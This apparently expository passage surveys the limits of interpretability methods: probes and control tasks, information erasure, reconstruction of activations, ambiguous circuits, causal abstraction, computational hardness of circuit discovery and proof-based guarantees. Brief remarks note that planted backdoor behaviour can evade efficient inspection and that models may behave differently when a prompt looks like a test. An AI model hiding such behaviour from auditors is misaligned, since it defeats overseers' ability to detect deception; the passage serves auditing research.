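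A model's output probabilities can also reveal the prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to these probabilities. In practice, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) recovered up to 60% of hidden prompts exactly from output probabilities alone. Recovering prompts matters a great deal for privacy, since a company that stores activations is in effect storing its users' text, but it is less useful to an auditor, who usually has the prompt already.

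Suppose the prompt asks for 48 × 36. A state that determines the prompt also determines the answer, 1,728, whether or not the model has done the multiplication. A powerful enough probe could recover the prompt from the state, do the multiplication itself and output 1,728. Nikolaou and colleagues note that when a probe fails to find something about the input, the reason can't be that the information is missing. By the same reasoning, a probe's success can't show that the model computed what the probe found, unless something limits what the probe could have computed itself.

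### Information that a particular reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build this limit into the definition of information. Let V be the set of prediction rules available to a reader, such as all linear probes. The usable information that h gives about Y is

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss that any rule in V can reach without seeing h, and H_V(Y | h) is the lowest that any rule in V can reach when it sees h. The loss is −log of the probability the rule gives to the right answer. If V contains every possible rule, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with an enemy's plans but hold almost no usable information for someone who can't break the code.

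A smaller example works the same way. Suppose an activation holds two numbers: a is 1 if one witness says the traffic light was red and 0 otherwise, and b is the same for another witness. Each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the other. An auditor wants to know whether the witnesses disagree. The two numbers settle the question, so the activation holds one bit about it. But a linear probe can only add up weighted copies of a and b, and no choice of weights does better than guessing, so its usable information is zero. Now suppose the next layer has a neuron c that is 1 only when both witnesses say red. Then

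disagreement = a + b − 2c

and a linear probe can read the answer perfectly. Its usable information has risen from zero to one bit.

The data-processing inequality still holds, because the total information about the disagreement was always one bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the more general point that computed features create no information but can make existing information more usable. On this view, much of what a network does is put information into a form that its later layers can use.

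A claim about what an activation contains is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the reader. Xu and colleagues show that even the fraction of variance explained is, apart from a scale factor, the usable information for a reader limited to linear regression. A language model trained to describe activations is a far stronger reader than a linear probe and should find more. For predicting behaviour, the most important reader is the set of model layers that still have to process the activation.

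### Catching a probe that has learned the answer itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a simple way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. They trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, using 45 labels and activations from ELMo, a language model that predates the wide use of transformers. They also made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label. If "cat" got label 17, it kept that label in every sentence. Because these labels mean nothing, a probe can learn them only by memorising the label for each word.

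| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. All three probes look equally good when judged only by the real labels. But the larger network learned the meaningless labels almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar.

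Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4, against 26.0 on the first). The probe may score higher on the first layer because that layer makes the word easier to identify, and the word's identity is often enough to guess its part of speech.

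For the same reason, the result of a control task depends on the activation as well as the probe. A probe can memorise a label for "cat" only if the activation shows that the word is "cat". *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions control tasks on these grounds, after its own probe did well on random labels even though other tests suggested that it was the least able to learn a task by itself.

Researchers now adapt the random labels to test for the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would help the model if patched into another run. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes, on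 Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, beat this control, so they had detected more than position.

### Erasing what a probe can read

A selective probe still doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT uses certain properties by erasing them from its final layer. They kept removing the directions that linear probes relied on until no new probe could do better than guessing the most common answer.

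Probes could tell where phrases began with 85% accuracy and where they ended with 83%, compared with about 59% for always guessing the most common answer. When Elazar and colleagues erased this information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words stayed at about 94%, but this task was easy because the input included the word to be predicted. When that word was hidden, accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.9% after they erased the starts of phrases and to 56.2% after they erased the ends. These drops were slightly larger than those from removing random directions. So the final step of prediction hardly depended on phrase boundaries, although earlier layers may have used them.

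Erasing parts of speech, by contrast, cut accuracy on the easy task from 94% to 12%, but the eraser itself probably caused much of this drop, because it removed 585 of the activation's 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test with more precise erasers that removed only 45 directions. Accuracy fell to 65% with one eraser and 71% with the other, and removing 45 random directions barely affected it. So BERT does use parts of speech, but less than the original test suggested. The researchers didn't have the data to repeat the test on phrase boundaries. The original result there probably still holds, because an eraser that removes too much should make a property look more important, not less.

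An eraser can also remove too little. LEACE, one of the two precise erasers, guarantees that no linear probe can recover the property from the activations it edits. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used it to erase a measure of spatial extent from one layer's output. After the next attention step, a linear probe could recover the measure almost as well as without the erasure. The information had remained in a form that no linear probe could read, and the model made it readable again. If behaviour doesn't change after an erasure, researchers should check whether the property has reappeared in later layers before concluding that the model doesn't use it.

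A property can also affect what a model says about itself without affecting what it does. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open models with directions based on descriptions of risk-taking people. The directions clearly changed the models' answers to personality questionnaires in 31 of 40 tests, but did not clearly change their choices in two games of risk in any of 40 tests. Directions based on the models' own choices in the games did roughly the opposite. Removing either group of directions left the other with 92% to 102% of its effect. An auditor who found the questionnaire directions might correctly conclude that the model represents itself as cautious, but could be badly wrong if they relied on this to predict its choices.

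### Counting the bits

A state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold at most 65,536 bits, but a model probably can't use nearly that many. When von Strauss rounded activations to 8 bits each, which halves the total, all the sampled prompts still had different states.

Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, tested how much text a single input vector could make a model reproduce. They optimised the vector until Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce a passage from a book word for word, then lengthened the passage and tried again. On average they reached 1,438 tokens. The model could have predicted much of this text without the vector, so the vector supplied only about 4,391 bits (3 bits per token), or about 7% of the theoretical maximum for a vector of this size.

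Models don't store text this way in normal use. When Tarasov and colleagues put one of these vectors in front of an ordinary prompt, the model did somewhat worse on multiple-choice questions and failed almost completely at tasks that required a written answer. They conclude that the vector steers the model into reciting the passage without representing its meaning in a usable form.

Now suppose someone describes the 4,096 numbers in 150 tokens from the vocabulary of 131,072. (These sizes are illustrative.) The description can carry at most 150 × 17 = 2,550 bits, or about 4% of what the state could hold. It can't reproduce the state exactly, but it might still explain most of the variance, depending on how the variance is spread out.

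If the numbers are independent Gaussians with equal variance, explaining a fraction F of the variance takes at least

½ log₂(1 / (1 − F))

bits for each number. For F = 0.75 this is exactly 1 bit, so the whole state needs 4,096 bits. A description of 2,550 bits could explain at most 58%. If a 150-token description does reach 75%, the assumption must be wrong, and the most likely reason is that the variance lies in far fewer than 4,096 directions. (The numbers might also not be Gaussian, since Gaussians are the hardest to compress for a given variance.)

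For example, suppose 200 directions share 90% of the variance equally. A description can then explain 75% of the total variance by capturing five-sixths of the variance in those directions and ignoring all other directions. This takes about 1.3 bits per direction, or about 260 bits in total.

Ordinary prose carries much less than 17 bits per token. At 3 bits per token, the rate implied by Tarasov and colleagues' figures, a 150-token description holds 450 bits. That is enough for the 200 directions, but would explain only 14% of the variance in 4,096 independent numbers. Even 500 tokens would explain only about 40%. The natural language autoencoders for Claude produce descriptions of up to that length and explain 60% to 80% of the variance, so Claude's activations are probably concentrated in relatively few directions, or follow other patterns that make them easy to compress. A good score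 therefore partly reflects how compressible the activations are, and doesn't mean that the text contains 60% to 80% of the information in them.

### What the unexplained part might be

Some of the variance a description misses may be noise, such as rounding errors or faint traces of text from much earlier in a conversation. But the missed variance could also determine what the model does next.

Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, distinguishes the directions in which activations vary most from those that most affect predictions. For a small change δ to an activation, the average change in the next-token probabilities, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is about

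½ δᵀ F δ

where F is now a matrix, the Fisher information, that describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. Suppose an activation has only two directions. One has a variance of 100 and a sensitivity of 0.0001, and the other has a variance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.5. A description that captures only the first explains 99% of the variance. Losing that direction would change the output by 0.005 nats, whereas losing the other would change it by 0.25, or 50 times as much.

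Real models have parts like the second direction. Claude's J-space, for example, accounts for at most a tenth of the variance. The features that Tiwari and colleagues removed to flip Gemma-2-9B's true-or-false answers together made up only 5.7% of the activation's length on average.

The formula applies only to small changes and can be a poor guide to large ones. Bell estimated the 128 most sensitive directions in the middle layer of Mistral-7B and removed them, which changed the next-token probabilities by only 0.06 nats. Keeping those directions and removing everything else changed the probabilities by at least 5 nats. In GPT-2 models the pattern was reversed. One possible explanation for the Mistral result is that the output is very sensitive to these directions but the activations normally contain little of them. The Mistral estimates used only 200 examples, and different halves of the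 data gave different directions.

The safer way to find out what a description missed is to replace the real activation with the reconstruction and run the model. If the model's answer changes much more than it does after a random error of the same size, the missing part probably mattered. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the missing part at that position and layer, though it may have had a copy elsewhere.

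Researchers can also take the unexplained part from one prompt and add it to the reconstruction from another. If the answer to the second prompt moves towards the answer to the first, the unexplained part contained relevant information. They need to run these experiments on the behaviour they care about, because a reconstruction that works well on ordinary text could still lose the information that makes a model behave differently when a prompt looks like a test.

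## What mathematics says about the limits of explanation

An intervention can show that an explanation of a model works, but a different explanation may work just as well. Some of the clearest results about this are theorems. A theorem applies to a real language model only if its assumptions are true of that model.

### Two explanations of one network

Suppose a network has to compute XOR, which means outputting "yes" when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. Its four neurons detect "a or b", "a and b", "only a" and "only b". The network subtracts the activation of "a and b" from the sum of the other three and outputs "yes" if the total is above 0.5.

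| a, b | "a or b" | "a and b" | "only a" | "only b" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a researcher removes the neurons "only a" and "only b", the remaining two still give the right answer every time. The same is true if the researcher removes "a or b" and "a and b" instead. Each remaining pair needs both of its neurons. One researcher could therefore report that the network checks for at least one input and then rules out the case of both, while another could report that it checks for each input without the other. Both would have a small circuit that reproduces the network perfectly.

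A stricter test shows that neither account is complete. If "a or b" and "a and b" were the whole mechanism, replacing their activations on the input (1, 0) with their values for (0, 0) would change the answer to "no". But the total is still 1, because "only a" is active, so the answer stays "yes". An auditor who tried to disable this behaviour by removing one circuit would fail for the same reason.

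In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues looked for this kind of ambiguity in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour and several interpretations of the same circuit. They also tested candidate algorithms by swapping activations between inputs. More than one algorithm passed this test perfectly, and a single algorithm could match several parts of the network equally well.

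The standard criteria for a good circuit don't remove the ambiguity. In the well-known study of how GPT-2 chooses "Mary" over "John", a circuit had to be faithful (it performs like the full model), complete (it leaves out nothing the model uses) and minimal (it has no unnecessary parts). *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* shows that a circuit can meet the formal versions of all three criteria and still contain a smaller circuit that also meets them. Removing components can even make an incomplete circuit complete.

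How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Any account that predicts or steers a model well is enough for someone who only wants to do that. Finding out whether a model is deceiving its users takes more, because one account could imply deception and another not, even if both predict the same outputs. Similarly, two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features.

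### When the map does the work

Researchers who say that a network carries out a particular algorithm often rely on causal abstraction. They match each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network's activations, change both in the same way and check that the outputs still agree. The test for whether Gemma and Llama carry the 1 when adding 17 and 25 used this method.

To make the match, researchers need an alignment map φ, a reversible function that rewrites a hidden state h as a new list of numbers. They choose a few entries of that list to stand for the variable, replace them with the entries from another input and convert the result back:

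h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the chosen entries taken from φ(h_other))

The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. In distributed alignment search, the strongest method in the *MIB* benchmark for locating variables, φ is linear, so it can rotate the space of activations but not bend it.

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, some map gives a perfect score for any algorithm and any network, provided that:

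- the possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as strings of text can;
- no two inputs give the network the same state at any layer;
- at every layer, some state leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables;
- the network performs the task correctly.

The proof works whatever method the network uses, because φ can do the algorithm's computation itself. If every state identifies its input, φ can in effect look up the input, compute the variable and write the result into the chosen entries. If a swap then produces a combination that no real input would, φ⁻¹ only has to map it to a state from which the rest of the network gives the required answer. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists.

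The assumptions are fairly realistic for language models. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof that prompts have unique final states supports the second, at least if activations have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, because a model with a large vocabulary may have tokens that no state would make the top choice, but this seems rare in practice. However, the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

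Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one set of experiments, Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights had to complete sentences like "Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Only the models with at least 160 million weights had learned the task, but a flexible nonlinear map matched an algorithm for the task to models of every size. It even scored 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

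The nonlinear maps sometimes failed. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, they matched one proposed algorithm only about half the time, probably because the maps were too small. The learned map also did badly on the Mary-and-John kind of task when the test sentences used names that weren't in its training sentences. If it had found how the model handles names in general, it should have worked on new ones.

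This suggests several ways to make the test informative again. Researchers can test the map on new names or topics. They can repeat the experiment on an untrained copy of the model and distrust any map that does equally well there. They can also limit the map's complexity, most simply by requiring it to be linear. For the largest Pythia model, the linear map's score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most flexible map scored nearly perfectly from the start.

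But using a linear map assumes that the model stores information linearly, and that assumption is sometimes wrong. Sutter and colleagues find the evidence for linear maps intuitively appealing but can't give a formal reason to prefer them, and even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. They recommend deciding case by case. Their result is a good reason to be careful when interpreting the *MIB* competition, where methods with nonlinear parts were better at locating variables. Those methods may have found variables in the model that linear ones miss, or they may have computed some of the variables themselves.

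### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Even if researchers agreed on what counts as the best explanation, they would still have to find it. A single MLP layer of the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 model has 6,400 neurons, and the number of possible subsets has 1,927 digits. Nobody can check them all, so the question is whether some method can find the best explanation without doing so.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard it is to find circuits in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), treating a circuit as a subset of neurons. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the full network when everything else is removed. The problem has a local version, for known inputs, and a global version, for every possible input.

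Most of the problems they studied are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving any one of them would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Computer scientists generally believe that no such method exists, an assumption written as P ≠ NP.

The proofs translate known hard problems into circuit-finding problems. One of these is CLIQUE, the problem of deciding whether a network of acquaintances contains k people who all know each other. Adolfi and colleagues convert any instance of CLIQUE into a neural network that has a small enough circuit exactly when such a group exists. A fast method for finding circuits would therefore also solve CLIQUE quickly.

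| What a researcher wants to find | For known inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit below a given size | NP-complete | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons that changes the output when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
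| A sufficient circuit of any size, with one neuron it can't lose | Fast | Unknown |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not another | Fast | Unknown |

The global version of the sufficient-circuit problem, in which the circuit must agree with the network on every input, is harder because even checking a proposed answer is difficult. A researcher can check a known input by running the circuit and comparing its output with the network's, but checking the global version means ruling out a disagreement on any possible input. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set often fail on other data.

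Settling for a nearly optimal circuit doesn't help in general. For several of these problems, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, and allowing the method to be wrong occasionally doesn't change this. Limiting the search to shallow networks or small circuits isn't enough to make it fast either. Checking every group of ten people among 1,000 means checking about 10²³ groups. A method whose running time grew exponentially only with the size of the group, such as one that took 2¹⁰ × 1,000 steps, would be practical. Under a second assumption, called FPT ≠ W[1], no such method exists for CLIQUE, and Adolfi and colleagues extend this result to most of their circuit problems.

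The problems that can be solved quickly are less ambitious but still useful. To find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it can't lose, a researcher can put the neurons in any order and remove them one at a time. If the output is right at the start and wrong once every neuron is gone, then at some point removing a single neuron must break it. Testing the halfway point and then repeatedly halving the remaining range finds such a break among 6,400 neurons in about 13 runs.

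The circuit just before the break is sufficient, and removing the next neuron in the order breaks it. But the circuit may contain thousands of neurons that it doesn't need, and a different order could give a different circuit. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular methods, such as removing one by one the parts that seem to have little effect, are probably finding circuits like this. That would explain why the circuits they find are often interesting but unnecessarily large, and why small changes in the set-up change the result.

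These limits apply to any efficient procedure, so they would also apply to AI researchers. Thousands of AI experts would let people search further but wouldn't make an NP-hard problem easy.

### What changed in October 2026

Some hardness results in computer science depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. *An Isomorphism between Subexponential and Parameterized Complexity Theory* reports that the best deterministic method known when the paper appeared took about 1.473ⁿ steps. ETH is the conjecture that no method can solve 3-SAT in 2^o(n) steps, which would eventually be fewer than cⁿ for every c greater than 1.

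On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 2^o(n) time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another, discovered by an internal Claude model, along with a proof in the formal language Lean. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is therefore false, and any result that depends on it is no longer supported.

Adolfi and colleagues' circuit results assume P ≠ NP and FPT ≠ W[1], not the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). P versus NP is still open. The second assumption is more closely connected to ETH, because ETH would be false if FPT and W[1] were equal. The converse isn't known to hold, so the new algorithms don't disprove FPT ≠ W[1], but they remove one of the usual reasons for believing it.

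A related paper, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, did use ETH. It proves that several problems about checking two-layer networks are W[1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs, then concludes from ETH that no method can limit the steep growth in running time to a factor that depends only on that number. The hardness proof still stands without ETH, and researchers can draw the same conclusion from the assumption that FPT ≠ W[1].

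In practice, nobody can search for circuits any faster than before. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

### Whether trained models are the hard cases

A hardness proof shows that every fast method fails on some networks. The networks in these proofs encode puzzles about acquaintances, and a model trained on text may be nothing like them. People solve many NP-complete problems every day because the cases they meet have a helpful structure, and software for 3-SAT and related problems often handles large practical cases. For known inputs, finding a small sufficient circuit and finding a small set of neurons to remove or patch are both NP-complete, so researchers can translate them into 3-SAT or a related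 problem and use the same software.

Redundancy is one structure that would help, because a search is more likely to find a circuit if the network contains many for the same behaviour. But as Adolfi and colleagues note, redundancy also makes it harder to identify a single right answer. The XOR network has this problem. A working circuit is easy to find, but it is wrong to stop there because other circuits also work.

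Considering only realistic inputs is a less reliable way to make explanation easier. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) proves that questions about which inputs account for a model's decision stay just as hard under this restriction if either the model or the network that identifies realistic inputs is an MLP. Simplifying the model helps only in extreme cases. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows that finding the smallest set of input values that fixes the output is easy for a single unit but very hard for an MLP. Adolfi and colleagues have since shown that one hidden layer is enough to make this problem NP-hard.

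The circuit proofs also require a circuit to give exactly the same output as the network. Researchers usually accept a circuit whose output is close, and Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether allowing small differences would make the search easier. They think the evidence so far suggests that trained networks are not generally easy cases.

That evidence is mixed. In the *MIB* benchmark, a fast gradient-based method found nearly faithful circuits for the Mary-and-John task but did much worse on harder science questions. Gao and colleagues found far smaller circuits in models trained to have few connections, so developers may be able to create the helpful structure themselves, though doing so takes a lot of computing power.

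### An effect through an unused pathway

Interventions are the main defence against explanations that only look right. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed how an intervention can have exactly the predicted effect and still mislead. A network with three neurons is enough to show the problem. Suppose the network receives a number s and its neurons have the activations

h = (s, 0, s), output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

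The network computes its output, s, through the third neuron. The first neuron also holds s, but the rest of the network doesn't use it. Changing the second neuron would strongly affect the output, but its value is always zero.

Suppose a researcher thinks the network stores s along the direction (1, 1, 0), which mixes the two neurons that play no part. The researcher runs the network with s = 1 and replaces the part of the activation along this direction with its value for s = 3. That part changes from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (1.5, 1.5, 0), so the activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as the researcher predicted.

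The unused copy of s in the first neuron determined how far the activation moved, and the movement switched on the second neuron, which is never active otherwise. Changing the first neuron alone would have had no effect. Replacing the second neuron's value with its value for another s would also have had no effect, since both are zero. Makelov and colleagues reported similar cases in language models, on the Mary-and-John task and on recalling facts.

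Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who work on distributed alignment search, replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad. Some explanations that everyone would accept count as illusions under it, so using it as a filter would discard good results. They also argued that the cases in real models came from the way Makelov's team had trained and tested the directions.

Both sides could be right, because the three-neuron example proves only that the problem can occur. The risk is probably greatest when researchers train a direction to produce the desired effect, since training can settle on any pathway that works. Researchers can check for the problem by splitting the direction into a part that affects later layers and a part that doesn't, then repeating the swap with only the part that does. In the example, the effect disappears. They can also check whether the intervention activates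 neurons that are normally inactive.

### Sensible features from random weights

In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. They used an automated system to label the features and score the labels. The labels scored about as well as those for trained models. A network with random weights hasn't learned any concepts, so a good label score can't show that a trained network has.

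The result makes sense because text already has a great deal of structure, and a random network preserves much of it. Different prompts still lead to different states, and the word "Monday" still affects those states in a fairly regular way. An autoencoder can therefore learn a feature that is active on "Monday", and a labelling system will describe it accurately. But the feature only reflects structure in the text and doesn't show what the model does with that text. Saliency maps had failed a similar check years earlier.

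Defenders of autoencoders can reply that this is a fault in the scores. A network needs no training to have a feature for one word, but it probably does need training to have a feature for music that expresses discontent. A score that treats both features alike will miss this difference. Heap and colleagues themselves recommend measuring how abstract features are and routinely comparing them with features from random networks.

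Interventions also distinguish a trained model from a random network. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model wrote a different rhyme. A random network can't write a rhyme, so it has no such behaviour to change. The untrained baseline therefore weakens claims based only on labels much more than claims that researchers have tested by changing the model's behaviour.

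Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of model can plant behaviour that no efficient inspection will find. This greatly strengthens the informal argument that models from an untrusted developer can't be proved harmless, but it doesn't show that ordinary training hides anything so well.

### What researchers can prove

Mathematics can also provide guarantees. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues used explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. The models had one attention layer and no MLP, and their task was to output the largest number in a short list.

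Someone could prove the model's accuracy without understanding it by running it on every input. If each input is a list of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, that takes nearly 17 million runs. Each extra item in the list multiplies the count by 64, so this soon becomes impossible.

An explanation can shorten the proof. Suppose the model pays most of its attention to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. Let w be the least attention it ever gives to the largest number, g the smallest lead that copying this number gives the right answer over any wrong one, and e the largest lead that any other number can give a wrong answer. Then the right answer wins by at least

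w × g − (1 − w) × e

If w is 0.8, g is 3 and e is 5, the margin is at least 2.4 − 1 = 1.4, so the model is right on every list. To find g and e, a researcher has to examine only pairs of numbers, and there are 4,096 of those. (The proofs for real models are more complicated.)

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 models trained from different random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more accurate understanding gave better bounds. An explanation can therefore be scored by the bound it produces instead of by how plausible its labels sound, since a wrong explanation would give a weak bound or none.

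The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is error without a pattern. Any real model differs slightly from the simplified explanation of it at thousands of points. If 10,000 such errors of size 0.01 have random signs, they mostly cancel and add up to about 1. But unless a proof shows why they cancel, it has to allow for a total of 100, which would far exceed the margin in the example. Checking every combination would solve this, but the proof would then be as long as one that tries every input.

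*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) builds guarantees into the search itself by automating the discovery of circuits that come with proofs of their properties. Such methods still have to check a network over a whole range of inputs, which quickly gets harder as the number of inputs grows. Models can now write long, computer-checked proofs, as the refutation of ETH shows, so the labour of writing proofs should matter less. But better proof-writing won't remove the small errors, which come from the weights.

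A proof also needs an exact statement to prove, such as "the output is the largest number in the list." Nobody has an equally exact definition of honesty for a model that talks to people, so even a complete account of the model's weights wouldn't yet let anyone prove that it is honest.
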